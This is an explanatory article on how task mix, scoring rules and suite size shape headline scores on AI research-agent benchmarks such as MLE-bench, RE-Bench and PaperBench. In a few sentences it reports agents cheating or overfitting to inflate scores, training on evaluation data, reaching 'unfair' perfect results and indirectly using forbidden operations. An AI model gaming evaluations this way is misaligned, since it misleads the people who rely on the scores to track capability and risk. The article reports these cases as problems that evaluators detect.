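# Domain composition of AI research agent benchmarks and its effect on measured progress

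## How AI agents are tested on machine learning research

Benchmarks for AI research agents measure how well language models can do some or all of the work of a machine learning researcher. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called a suite, and its makers combine the results into a single headline score. The tasks vary widely and include predicting taxi fares from a table, speeding up a program for a graphics chip, and rebuilding the experiments of a published paper. Agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, so the share of each kind in a suite (its domain composition, or task mix) affects both the score and how fast it appears to rise. Anyone who uses the score to judge progress therefore has to ask whether a different set of tasks would change the conclusion.

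### Which parts of research a machine can score

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. They run the experiments, which for a large training run means spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which often gives them a new idea and starts the process again. Much of the day-to-day work is tuning, in which researchers train a model, look at its errors, change a setting and train it again.

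A benchmark can score the middle of this cycle automatically. Once someone has set the goal and the metric (say, the lowest possible error on a given set of images), a program can run the agent's submission and measure the result. The beginning and end of the cycle are harder to score this way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that step-by-step improvement on a metric will not get an agent to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or notice that an approach has failed and start over.

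This may be slightly too strong for the choice of ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. But such a test can be scored only after someone has tried both ideas.

### What the agent gets

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to write and run code, then reading the output and acting on it. The scaffold is the program around the model that prompts it, runs its code and decides what it tries next. In its main experiments, *ResearchGym* (2026) ran GPT-5 in a plain loop that ended when the agent submitted its work or ran out of budget. The researchers also tried AI-Scientist-v2 and ML-Master, two scaffolds that search a tree of candidate solutions. ML-Master had the best result at the time on MLE-bench, a suite of competitions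 from the website Kaggle. Both scaffolds did so poorly on ResearchGym's tasks that their results went into an appendix, though this may be partly because the researchers had to adapt them first. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a scaffold that does well on one collection of tasks may do badly on another.

Suites also differ in what they give the agent at the start. For each of the 18 tasks in *FML-bench* (2026), the agent receives a description, a working codebase, that code's existing results, and a list of the files it may edit, so the suite tests whether the agent can improve a method. AIRS-Bench, which *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses for its experiments, has 20 tasks from recent papers and provides no baseline code, so the agent has to build a method itself.

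Benchmarks also differ in the budget they give agents, which can cap money, hours or experiments. ResearchGym gave its agents $10 in model fees and 12 hours per run. FML-bench limits how many times an agent can run the validation command, so time spent deliberating between experiments doesn't count against the budget. *AIM* (2026), which tests agents on ten tasks from a suite called AutoLab, sets different limits for different kinds of work: 300 runs in 6 hours for speeding up ordinary software, 60 runs in 12 hours for graphics-chip code, and 60 runs in 24 hours for developing models. Agents don't always use their full budget. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a suite of seven tasks that each fit on a single graphics card, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 stopped after 50.15% of its allotted time on average, while the other agents typically used all of theirs.

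Benchmark makers interpret an agent's result by comparing it with a human baseline, which is the result people achieved on the same task. The baseline can be a competition leaderboard, a solution an expert wrote in advance (AutoLab has one for every task), or the scores of specialists recruited to work under a time limit, as in RE-Bench. How informative the comparison is depends on the people in it, and Chan and colleagues want every such result to come with a statement of how skilled they were.

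### The task domains

Tabular prediction is a core task in data science. In a Kaggle competition on New York taxi fares, for example, competitors received a table of past rides, with the time, pick-up and drop-off coordinates, number of passengers and fare, and a second table of rides without the fares. They submitted predictions of the missing fares and were scored on the size of the error. An AI agent that attempts such a competition is given the same task.

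Vision tasks use images as data. In the semantic segmentation task in 1GC-7RC, for example, a model labels every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belongs to. The agent receives the images and one graphics card, trains a model from scratch, and submits a checkpoint, the file that holds the trained model. Even within vision, agents were often better at image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole image, than at segmentation from scratch. The paper attributes this to the language models having seen far more material about classification.

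Language-model training tasks have two common forms, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an example of each. In the NanoGPT task, the agent gets one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip), the training code for a small language model, and a target for how well the model must predict unseen text. It submits a modified script that reaches the target sooner. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent gets a small model that has already had its basic training, one H100, internet access and five hours to make the model better at, for example, school mathematics. It must choose the data and training method itself.

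Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists a task that applies reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to a quadruped, a four-legged robot. In such tasks, the agent typically receives a simulator and some training code and submits a trained controller, which is scored by the reward it collects in new simulated runs.

Kernel optimization is closer to engineering. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor in thousands of parallel copies and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Training a model consists largely of running kernels repeatedly, so a faster kernel reduces the computing time every experiment needs. In KernelGen 1P, an evaluation for OpenAI's own hardware, the agent receives a development environment, reference materials, and tests for correctness and speed. It must submit a kernel that gives the right answers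 and runs faster than the baseline OpenAI supplied.

In a replication task, the agent must reproduce the experiments of a published paper. PaperBench gives the agent the paper and requires it to write the code itself. CORE-Bench also provides the original code and data, which presumably makes the task easier.

In open-ended research tasks, the agent chooses the question, the method or the measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for graphics processors, and unrestricted web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

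### Three ways of scoring

The easiest score to obtain is a measured number, such as an error, a running time or an accuracy. Raw numbers from different tasks can't be meaningfully added together, so benchmark makers convert them to a common scale by picking reference points. In PostTrainBench Lite, zero is the score of the model as the agent received it, and one is the score of a version that already has full instruction training. In AIRS-Bench, zero is the worst score of any agent tested, one is the best published result when the suite was released, and the headline score is a plain average over tasks. OpenAI ranks solutions to its 72 Kaggle-style problems against a pool of strong solutions that it generated beforehand with a heavier setup. Different reference points would give the same work a different score, though none of these choices is wrong.

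Agents can also inflate their measured scores by overfitting to the test or by cheating. An agent that could see its test score after every experiment would end up fitting its solution to the test, so FML-bench shows it only validation results. When the budget runs out, the framework picks the version with the best validation results and runs it once on data the agent has never seen. For PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI uses a language model to check for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the evaluation data, and gives any flagged run a score of zero.

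When the result of a task is not a single number, a second model can grade it against a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains. Anthropic's internal evaluation CoBench, described in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, works this way. The model under test receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date and has to find the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. The grading model compares the diagnosis with the cause the engineers found. This method is still inexpensive to run and repeatable, but the score also depends on the grading model's judgment.

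Experts can judge work that a rubric doesn't cover, such as a paper on a new question, but they are slow. Kirgis and colleagues had the original authors review the agents' papers, and could study only two because a thorough review takes an expert days. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind peer review removes this bias but adds a lot of noise. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave a set of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

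These costs affect what benchmarks contain. In a selective overview of 15 evaluations and demonstrations of AI research, Kirgis and colleagues class 12 as automatically verifiable and 3 as relying on human review. A large suite is much easier to build from tasks that a program can grade, whether or not those tasks make up most of research.

### Why the scores matter

AI companies use these tests to judge how close their models are to automating AI research, which could speed up AI progress beyond what present safeguards can handle. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research, defined as either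 a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High requires stronger security, and at Critical OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI describes frameworks like this one as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

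Both companies use tests as evidence of a model's effect on a whole research organisation, and neither defines its threshold as a benchmark score. Someone therefore has to judge which tests are good evidence, and that judgement changes over time. OpenAI's self-improvement evaluations for GPT-5.2-Codex used a set of the company's own code changes, 30 MLE-bench competitions and 10 PaperBench papers. By GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI had dropped paper replication and added tests of kernels, language-model training and debugging real research experiments. It had also replaced many of the Kaggle problems because models scored near the maximum on them or because the results were uninformative. Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, still below OpenAI's indicative mark for High. Two months later OpenAI rated Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2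 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Anthropic's recent models beat the best human results on many of its automated research tasks, so the company no longer gives those tasks much weight and did not run them for Claude Mythos 5.1. It relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model. Although the automated tasks alone would have suggested something quite different, Anthropic concluded from this experience that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its staff, especially the senior ones.

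These benchmarks also matter to forecasters, because many predictions of explosive AI progress assume that agents will soon do AI research themselves. Chan and colleagues observed in March 2026 that current evaluations mostly cover tasks related to software engineering, a category in which they include MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench. The label is broad, since these benchmarks include training models and replicating papers, but it correctly implies that they leave out other parts of research, mainly generating and choosing ideas. Chan and colleagues call for more tests of those skills and of safety work such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. How much the omission distorts measured progress depends on whether agents are improving at choosing ideas as fast as they are at writing code.

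## How the task mix enters a headline score

Most headline scores are weighted averages. Suppose that domain d carries a share w(d) of a suite's total weight, and that an agent succeeds on a fraction p(d) of the tasks in it. The headline score is then

S = Σ w(d) · p(d),

where the shares add up to one. People rarely set the shares directly. If every task counts the same, a domain's share is the number of its tasks divided by the total, so the shares follow from which tasks the makers could find, grade and afford to run.

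Moving a share ε of the total weight from domain a to domain b changes the score by ε · [p(b) − p(a)], where p is the agent's success rate in each domain. The change is large only if the agent is much better at one of the two. If its success rates are 80% and 40%, moving a tenth of the total weight changes the score by four percentage points. An agent that does equally well in every domain gets the same score from any mix.

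If the suite stays fixed while agents improve, measured progress is

ΔS = Σ w(d) · Δp(d),

and the same shift of weight changes it by ε · [Δp(b) − Δp(a)]. Level and progress therefore depend on the mix in different ways. Extra weight on a domain where agents already do well raises the score, but it steepens the trend only if agents are also improving faster there than elsewhere.

Saturation is the extreme case. Once agents solve nearly every task in a domain, Δp is zero, so the domain adds its full share to every later score but nothing to later progress. If half of a suite is saturated, a 20-point gain on the other half raises the headline score by only 10 points. The curve flattens even if agents keep improving on the remaining tasks at the same rate.

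If the makers then replace the saturated tasks, the shares change along with the success rates. With 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later,

S₁ − S₀ = Σ w₀(d) · [p₁(d) − p₀(d)] + Σ [w₁(d) − w₀(d)] · p₁(d).

The first sum is progress on the old mix. The second is the effect of changing the mix, and is negative when harder tasks replace easier ones. It is equally valid to weight the progress by the new shares and multiply the change in shares by the old success rates, which usually gives a slightly different split. The first version requires the new agent's results on the tasks that the benchmark's makers dropped, and the second requires the old agent's results on the tasks they added, either of which may not exist.

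### A worked example from MLE-bench

MLE-bench illustrates this conveniently because its 75 Kaggle competitions are divided into three complexity tiers. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) assigned the tiers in *MLE-bench* by estimating how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Low-complexity competitions take under two hours, medium ones two to ten hours, and high ones more than ten. The tiers aren't domains, since each can contain several kinds of task, but the same arithmetic applies.

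The leaderboard in the *MLE-Bench* code repository gives each agent's medal rate, the percentage of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal in the original competition. An October 2024 entry that combines the scaffold AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview has a rate of 17.1%. A February 2026 entry that combines the scaffold MLEvolve with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reaches 61.3%. The table breaks the difference down by tier and measures it on four scales. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a medal rate of 80% means odds of four to one.

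| Tier | Tasks | AIDE | MLEvolve | Gain in points | Medal rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by | Failure rate divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 35.9% | 80.3% | 44.4 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 38 | 8.5% | 57.9% | 49.4 | 6.9 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| High | 15 | 11.7% | 42.2% | 30.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The medium tier improved most in percentage points and in odds, followed by the low tier and then the high tier. The low tier improved least as a multiple of its starting rate, because a rate that starts at 36% can't triple, but its failure rate fell the most proportionally. Someone who wants to know how many more competitions an agent can now handle would probably look at points, and someone who needs an agent that rarely fails would look at the failure rate.

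The next table recomputes the headline for suites with other shares, leaving the results in each tier as they are.

| Suite | AIDE | MLEvolve | Gain in points | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.1% | 61.3% | 44.2 | 3.6 |
| Three tiers weighted equally | 18.7% | 60.1% | 41.5 | 3.2 |
| Low tier only | 35.9% | 80.3% | 44.4 | 2.2 |
| High tier only | 11.7% | 42.2% | 30.6 | 3.6 |

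Here the mix affects the score much more than the gain. Each headline score is a weighted average of the three tiers, so depending on the weights, MLEvolve could score anywhere from 42% to 80%, while the gain would stay between 30.6 and 49.4 points. Agents made a lot of progress on these competitions under any weighting.

The low-only suite isn't hypothetical. The repository recommends the low tier, under the name Lite, to anyone who finds the full set too expensive. A careless reader who compared AIDE's full score with MLEvolve's Lite score would see a gain of 63.2 points, of which 44.2 are progress on the full mix and 19.0 come from the change of tasks. (The other way of splitting the difference gives 44.4 and 18.8.)

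This comparison doesn't measure progress in language models alone, because the two entries differ in scaffold and running time as well as model. AIDE had 24 hours per competition and MLEvolve had 12. Other entries on the leaderboard suggest that scaffolds and time affect the tiers unevenly. R&D-Agent, another scaffold, also ran o1-preview for 24 hours and beat AIDE by 12.3 points on the low tier and 7.0 on the high tier, but by only half a point on the medium tier. PiEvolve, which relies mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, has entries at both 12 and 24 hours. The longer run scored 13.2 points higher on the medium tier, but only 6.1 higher on the low tier and 4.5 higher on the high tier. A suite made up only of medium-tier competitions would therefore show a large gain from PiEvolve's extra time and almost none from replacing AIDE with R&D-Agent.

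### Scoring rules as hidden weights

The scoring rule determines how much p(d) changes when an agent's work improves. A task's effective weight is roughly its nominal share multiplied by the slope of the scoring rule at the agent's current level.

With medals, that slope is zero almost everywhere. An agent that climbs from the bottom of a leaderboard to just below bronze gains nothing, and neither does one that climbs from bronze to first place. The threshold also varies with the size of the competition. MLE-bench follows Kaggle in giving bronze to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 places in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in larger ones. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues keep this variation because it is meant to make a medal reflect a similar achievement in every competition. A different threshold would give a very different headline score. In their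 runs, AIDE with o1-preview made a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts, beat the median competitor in 29.4%, won a medal of any kind in 16.9% and won gold in 9.4%. In some competitions, the slope at the threshold is extremely steep. The repository lists three in the low tier with leaderboards so crowded that the top score barely differs from the median, so a tiny improvement can take an agent from the middle of the field to a medal.

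An average over rubric items gives the most weight to whatever the rubric's writers divided most finely. If they break one experiment into 30 items and another into 10, the first counts three times as much, unless they correct for this with explicit weights. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a suite on inventing better machine learning methods, uses weights that people assign to the metrics within each setting of a task, so readers can see the judgement behind the weighting.

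AIRS-Bench has the most elaborate rule of the suites considered here. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, convert an agent's raw result s into a normalized score:

NS = [φ(s) − φ(worst)] / [φ(record) − φ(worst)], with φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − optimum|.

The worst run by any agent scores zero, and the best published result (the record) scores one. The optimum is the best value the metric allows, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for an error. The logarithm makes every tenfold reduction in the distance to the optimum count equally, so going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy raises the score as much as going from 90% to 99%.

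They also rescored the same runs without the logarithm. The headline score, averaged over the 20 tasks and all 14 agents, is 0.21 with the logarithm and 0.33 without it. The five tasks on predicting molecular properties make up a quarter of the suite but contribute 36% of the headline score with the logarithm and 45% without it. The transform also changes which domain the agents appear best at. Without the logarithm, the five molecular tasks have the highest scores, but with it, two tasks on comparing pairs of sentences come first.

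The likely reason is that a plain scale gives high scores too easily when one run has done very badly. Suppose the worst run has an error of 100, the record is 0.01, and an agent gets 1. The agent's error is 99% lower than the worst run's, so it scores 0.99 on the plain scale, but on the logarithmic scale it is halfway to the record and scores 0.5. A drawback is that the logarithmic score still depends on the worst run. If someone later tests an agent whose error is 10,000 and recalculates, the first agent's logarithmic score rises from 0.5 to 0.67 although its work hasn't changed.

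Failed runs score zero, the same as the worst valid result. Only 55% of the submissions in the original experiments were valid, so the headline score also depends heavily on whether an agent produces a valid submission at all.

The logarithm can make scores extremely large near the optimum. *AIRA_2* (2026), which tests a newer agent on AIRS-Bench, reports a run that reached 100% accuracy on a pronoun-resolution task. The logarithm of zero distance is infinite, so the normalized score and any average that includes it are infinite too. The paper notes that such perfect results usually come from unfair solutions. Far from the optimum, the transform makes little difference. On a code-generation task where the record was 0.187 and the agent reached 0.281, the score is 1.59 with the logarithm and about 1.50 without. Both are above one, so a strong result on this task can offset a poor one elsewhere.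 *MLS-Bench* avoids this with a bounded score, which gives one half for matching a reference result and never exceeds one.

### The weight of a single task

If a suite weights its n tasks equally, each accounts for 1/n of the score. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes RE-Bench, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built from seven hand-crafted environments. In a suite of that size, one task is worth 14.3 points out of 100, compared with 5 points in a suite of 20, such as AIRS-Bench, and 1.3 points in MLE-bench.

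In a small suite, a large gain on one task can look like general progress. In *AI Research Preference Models*, a method for choosing which experiments to run raised an agent's average score on AIRS-Bench from 0.684 to 0.729. A rise of 0.9 on a single task, from near the worst result to near the published record, would have been enough to produce the whole gain. The paper also estimates how often a run with the method beats a run without it on a randomly chosen task, a measure that one large improvement can't dominate.

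Published error bars usually omit the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. MLEvolve's 61.3% has a standard error of 1.3 points, which measures variation across repeated runs on the same 75 competitions. If these competitions are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as large as √(p(1 − p)/n), or 5.6 points. It would reach that limit if, on each competition, the agent either always won a medal or never did. At the same success rate, the limit is 10.9 points for 20 tasks and 18.4 for seven.

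Careful selection can help a small set of tasks represent a larger pool. Lupidi and colleagues built about 100 tasks and searched for a subset of 20 that kept the category proportions and reproduced the agents' average scores on the full pool. No agent's average differed by more than 0.02. But they checked the match on the same agents they had used to choose the subset, so it may not hold for stronger agents, which may succeed on different tasks.

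A long rubric can make a suite look much larger than it is. PaperBench reports 8,316 rubric items from 20 papers, or about 416 per paper. Items from one paper usually depend on the same data, code and environment, so an agent that can't get the main training run to work will fail most of the items about its results. The usual statistical correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per paper and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 8,316 items carry as much information as about 66 independent ones. If items from the same paper were perfectly correlated, they would carry only as much information as 20 independent items.

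### The problem of scale

Which tier improved most in the MLE-bench example depended on which of the four scales was used. Settling the question would require an interval scale of capability, on which a gain of one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, whereas a ranking gives only the order. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no natural interval scale. The medal rate measures how often an agent wins medals, but equal gains in medal rate may not be equal gains in skill.

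Item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, is the standard attempt to construct such a unit. It models the chance of success as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the test-taker's capability, D is the task's difficulty, α is how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve, normally the logistic. Under this model, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. The logarithm of the odds in the first table is essentially this scale. If all tasks are equally sharp, the gains are 2.0 units for the low tier, 2.7 for the medium and 1.7 for the high.

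Lewis objects that the units come from the choice of curve, which is a convention. A straight line cut off at both ends fits the data almost as well as the curve used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes in this way from about 50 benchmarks. Even with the right curve, the unit would measure the ability to succeed on the benchmark's tasks, which may not be proportional to the ability people care about.

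The mix of tasks also affects an index of many benchmarks, because people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. Epoch's index began to rise faster around the middle of 2024, at about the time many new benchmarks appeared. Most of these tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the new reasoning models. Lewis estimates that the new benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The change of benchmarks could therefore account for some or all of the apparent acceleration, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would also fit it. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same effect inside a single suite. If many of the suite's tasks depend on one skill, the score jumps when a model acquires that skill, and the jump looks like a general improvement.

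The post concludes that scores from a mix of tasks can support loose rankings and milestones, but not claims about slopes, sudden jumps or the date at which a trend will reach some level. Lewis also accepts that the ranking roughly holds. With several domains, however, even the ranking can depend on the mix. Two MLE-bench entries from autumn 2025, R&D-Agent and the Operand ensemble, both mainly use GPT-5. R&D-Agent leads by 68.2% to 63.6% on the low tier, a gap of less than two standard errors, while Operand leads by 39.6% to 35.1% on the full suite. The ranking of two agents is independent of the mix only when one is at least as good in every domain. MLEvolve beats AIDE on all three tiers, so it would lead under any weighting of them.

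Some comparisons of size are also possible without a unit. In Lewis's example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States, although democracy has no unit. The MLE-bench tiers contain a stricter case. The medium tier rose from 8.5% to 57.9%, a range that contains the high tier's rise from 11.7% to 42.2%. The medium tier's gain is therefore larger on any scale that rises with the medal rate, as long as the same scale applies to both tiers. The low tier's place in the order kept changing because its range, from 35.9% to 80.3%, only partly overlaps with the other two.

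When this kind of reasoning can't settle a question about size, both authors prefer quantities that already have a meaning, such as what people will pay for a better model. They disagree about time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. A headline score could have such a meaning if its task shares matched a real body of work, such as the hours an AI laboratory spends on each kind of task. One point would then represent one percent of those hours. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues chose competitions to reflect the everyday skills of engineers at leading laboratories, but could only pick from those Kaggle had hosted. They acknowledge that Kaggle competitions come with clear problem statements, clean data and a fixed metric, which real AI research often lacks.

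## What the main suites contain and what they leave out

None of the main suites was designed to match the proportions of different kinds of work in an AI laboratory. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses competitions that Kaggle had already hosted. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses published papers whose authors agreed to help with the grading scheme. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that senior researchers and engineers contributed from their own work. The mix of domains is largely a by-product of where the tasks came from.

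The table shows the mix of tasks in five suites and in Lite, the smaller version of MLE-bench. AutoLab's categories come from its makers. The other shares come from counting the tasks in each suite's list, by type of data for MLE-bench and FML-bench and by field for RE-Bench and PaperBench. The time limits and hardware are the ones the makers used in their own experiments. Users of MLE-bench and PaperBench may choose other budgets and are only asked to report them.

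| Suite | Tasks | Share of each domain | Time limit | Hardware | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 | Images and video 55%, text 23%, tables and other structured data 11%, instrument signals 7%, audio 5% | 24 hours | One A10 | Medal or no medal, by the Kaggle leaderboard |
| MLE-bench Lite | 22 | Images 45%, text 27%, tables 18%, audio 9% | 24 hours | One A10 | As above |
| RE-Bench | 7 | Language-model training and repair 57%, training speed 14%, kernels 14%, scaffolding 14% | 8 hours (for human experts) | GPU | A separate measure for each task |
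| PaperBench | 20 | Vision and image generation 35%, language models 25%, reinforcement learning 20%, probabilistic inference 15%, physics 5% | 12 hours | One A10 | Weighted share of rubric items met |
| FML-bench | 18 | Images 72%, tables and synthetic data 22%, language models 6% | 100 validation runs of up to 40 minutes | One A100 | Improvement over a baseline |
| AutoLab | 36 | System optimization 42%, puzzles 28%, model development 19%, CUDA kernels 11% | 2 to 12 hours | CPU only, or one H100 or L40S | 0 to 1, set by a baseline and an expert's solution |

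The suites overlap little. More than half of MLE-bench is image problems, while RE-Bench has none. More than half of AutoLab is system optimization and GPU kernels, neither of which is in MLE-bench.

### MLE-bench

To build *MLE-Bench*, OpenAI's researchers began with the 5,673 competitions that Kaggle listed as completed in May 2024. They dropped those organised by community members, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand against nine criteria. They kept 75 and set aside another seven for developing agents. At least two engineers from leading AI companies checked each competition in the final set.

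Four of the criteria are practical. The competition must be over, its licence must allow reuse, it must not require downloads from other websites, and its dataset must not be in wide use elsewhere, as the handwritten digits of MNIST are. The other five restrict the kind of work:

- Winning a medal must take skills that matter in modern machine learning.
- The description must be complete enough to solve the problem without hints from the discussion forum.
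- The training and test data must come from the same distribution, so that a new test set can be cut from the public training data.
- The grader must be able to compute the metric locally.
- The submission must be a CSV file (a plain-text table) or a notebook that produces one.

The last two rule out several of the domains that other suites test. A CSV file can hold one prediction for each test case, and the grader compares the predictions with the right answers. That doesn't work for kernel optimization, where the submission is a program. A table of a kernel's outputs could show that they are correct, but not how fast the kernel ran. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because a controller's actions change the situations it faces next, so nobody can list them in advance. The grader has to run the controller in a simulator. Kaggle does host contests in which submitted programs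 play games against each other, but an entry's rank depends on the other entrants, so a local grader can't reproduce it.

An open research question has neither an answer key nor an agreed metric, so it fails both of those criteria, and usually the one about complete descriptions as well. A machine can, however, score kernels and controllers by running the submission, as RE-Bench and AutoLab do for kernels. MLE-bench lacks them because of its submission format, and a later version could add them.

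Of the 75 competitions, 41 use images or video, 17 use text, 8 use tables or other structured data, 5 use signals from instruments, and 4 use audio. A few could go in another group, such as the competition on the progression of lung disease, which combines CT scans with patient records. OpenAI's researchers also labelled each competition with a narrower problem type, such as image segmentation or text classification, but they give the number of types as 15 in one place and list 19 in another.

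The mix also differs between the three complexity tiers:

- **Low:** 10 of the 22 competitions use images, and 6 use text.
- **Medium:** 20 of the 38 use images or video, and 11 use text.
- **High:** 11 of the 15 use images or video, and none use text or audio.

Comparing tiers therefore partly means comparing domains. An agent that is good at text and poor at vision would appear to struggle with hard problems even if difficulty did not affect its performance.

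The low tier, which is also the Lite set, contains eight competitions on image classification, four on text classification, four on tabular data, two on audio, and two on rewriting English or Russian text as it would be read aloud. The remaining two are other image tasks, including one on cleaning up scans of dirty documents. Lite has no competitions on segmentation, object detection, video or instrument signals. It keeps half of the full set's tabular competitions, and their share rises from 11% to 18%.

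The suite's 75 competitions cover fewer than 75 distinct problems, because some are closely related. Three are successive editions of a contest on identifying plants from pressed specimens, two are editions of a contest on recognising animals in camera-trap photographs, three are on plant disease, and two are on toxic comments. OpenAI's researchers rated the 2019 camera-trap contest as high complexity and the 2020 one as medium, so even the complexity tiers depend on fine judgements.

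Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases OpenAI's researchers made a new test set, usually from 10% of the training data, so agents and the people on the leaderboard are scored on different data. The researchers checked that sample submissions scored about the same on both sets, and they expect the comparison to hold best on average. The method works well for large datasets but less well for tiny ones. The contest on finding ink in scrolls from Vesuvius came with three training samples, so its new test set is a single sample. The benchmark's maintainers have since found four competitions, one of them in the Lite set, whose files give away some or all of the answers.

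### RE-Bench

A later METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), describes each of RE-Bench's seven environments. In two of them, the agent must make something run faster. In one, it receives a script that fine-tunes a language model and must shorten the script's running time without changing what the script does. In the other, it writes a GPU kernel for a prefix sum, a running total over a long list of numbers.

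Three environments are scored on a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In the first, the agent receives a trained model with scrambled embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) and must restore as much of the model's performance as it can. In the second, the agent must predict the best trade-off between model size and training steps for a given amount of computation, using only training runs less than a fiftieth as large. In the third, it must build a text-prediction model from a short list of permitted operations that excludes division and exponentiation.

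In one of the last two environments, the agent turns GPT-2 into a chatbot, which a larger model judges against two other versions of GPT-2. In the other, the agent writes prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in Rust. All of the environments except the kernel one are about language models. This makes RE-Bench much closer than MLE-bench to what AI companies do, although its models are small or old enough to use in an eight-hour experiment.

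METR intended each environment to take a human expert about eight hours. Starace and colleagues point out that on most of them the agent can call the scoring function while it works, so it always knows how well it is doing, which a researcher with a new idea rarely does. In the environment with restricted operations, models sometimes use a forbidden operation indirectly. An automatic check can't catch this, though METR found that it made no meaningful difference to its results.

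METR also lists ways in which its task suites, including RE-Bench, differ from real work. A program must be able to score every task, which limits the form a solution can take and leaves less room for value judgements. No task involves working with or competing against other agents. Few tasks penalise a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR also says that few of its tasks require the agent to economise on a scarce resource, but this applies mainly to its other suites, since RE-Bench's scaling problem centres on limited computation.

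### PaperBench

PaperBench starts from papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected for a spotlight or a talk. Starace and colleagues first used GPT-4o to filter out papers without a substantial experiment, papers that mainly present software, and papers that leave out details a reader would need. They also removed any paper that needed training across several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. Another filter removed papers where at least three quarters of the authors had affiliations that made cooperation unlikely, because of constraints on working with commercial laboratories or certain countries. The researchers then drew papers at random from the rest, read them for remaining problems, and contacted the teams behind 42 papers to find 20 that agreed to take part.

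These filters make sense for a test that has to run on one machine and needs the authors' help. But they also remove much of the research that large AI companies do, which is the kind their safety frameworks mainly focus on.

Of the 20 papers in PaperBench, seven are on vision or image generation, five on language models, and four on reinforcement learning. Three are on probabilistic inference, which estimates unknown quantities together with their uncertainty, and one is on neural networks that solve equations from physics. No other suite in the table has a large share of reinforcement learning.

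Each paper has a rubric that two research engineers drafted and one of the paper's authors checked. The rubric divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in items that a grader can mark as pass or fail. There are 8,316 of these items, of three types:

- 3,674 items (44%) ask whether the agent's code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- 4,076 items (49%) ask whether a particular step ran.
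- 566 items (7%) ask whether a result matches the paper.

The number of items is a poor guide to how much each part counts toward the score, because the rubric's writers weighted each branch by importance and the headline score is a plain average over papers. The physics paper has 1,963 items, nearly a quarter of the total, but contributes a twentieth of the score.

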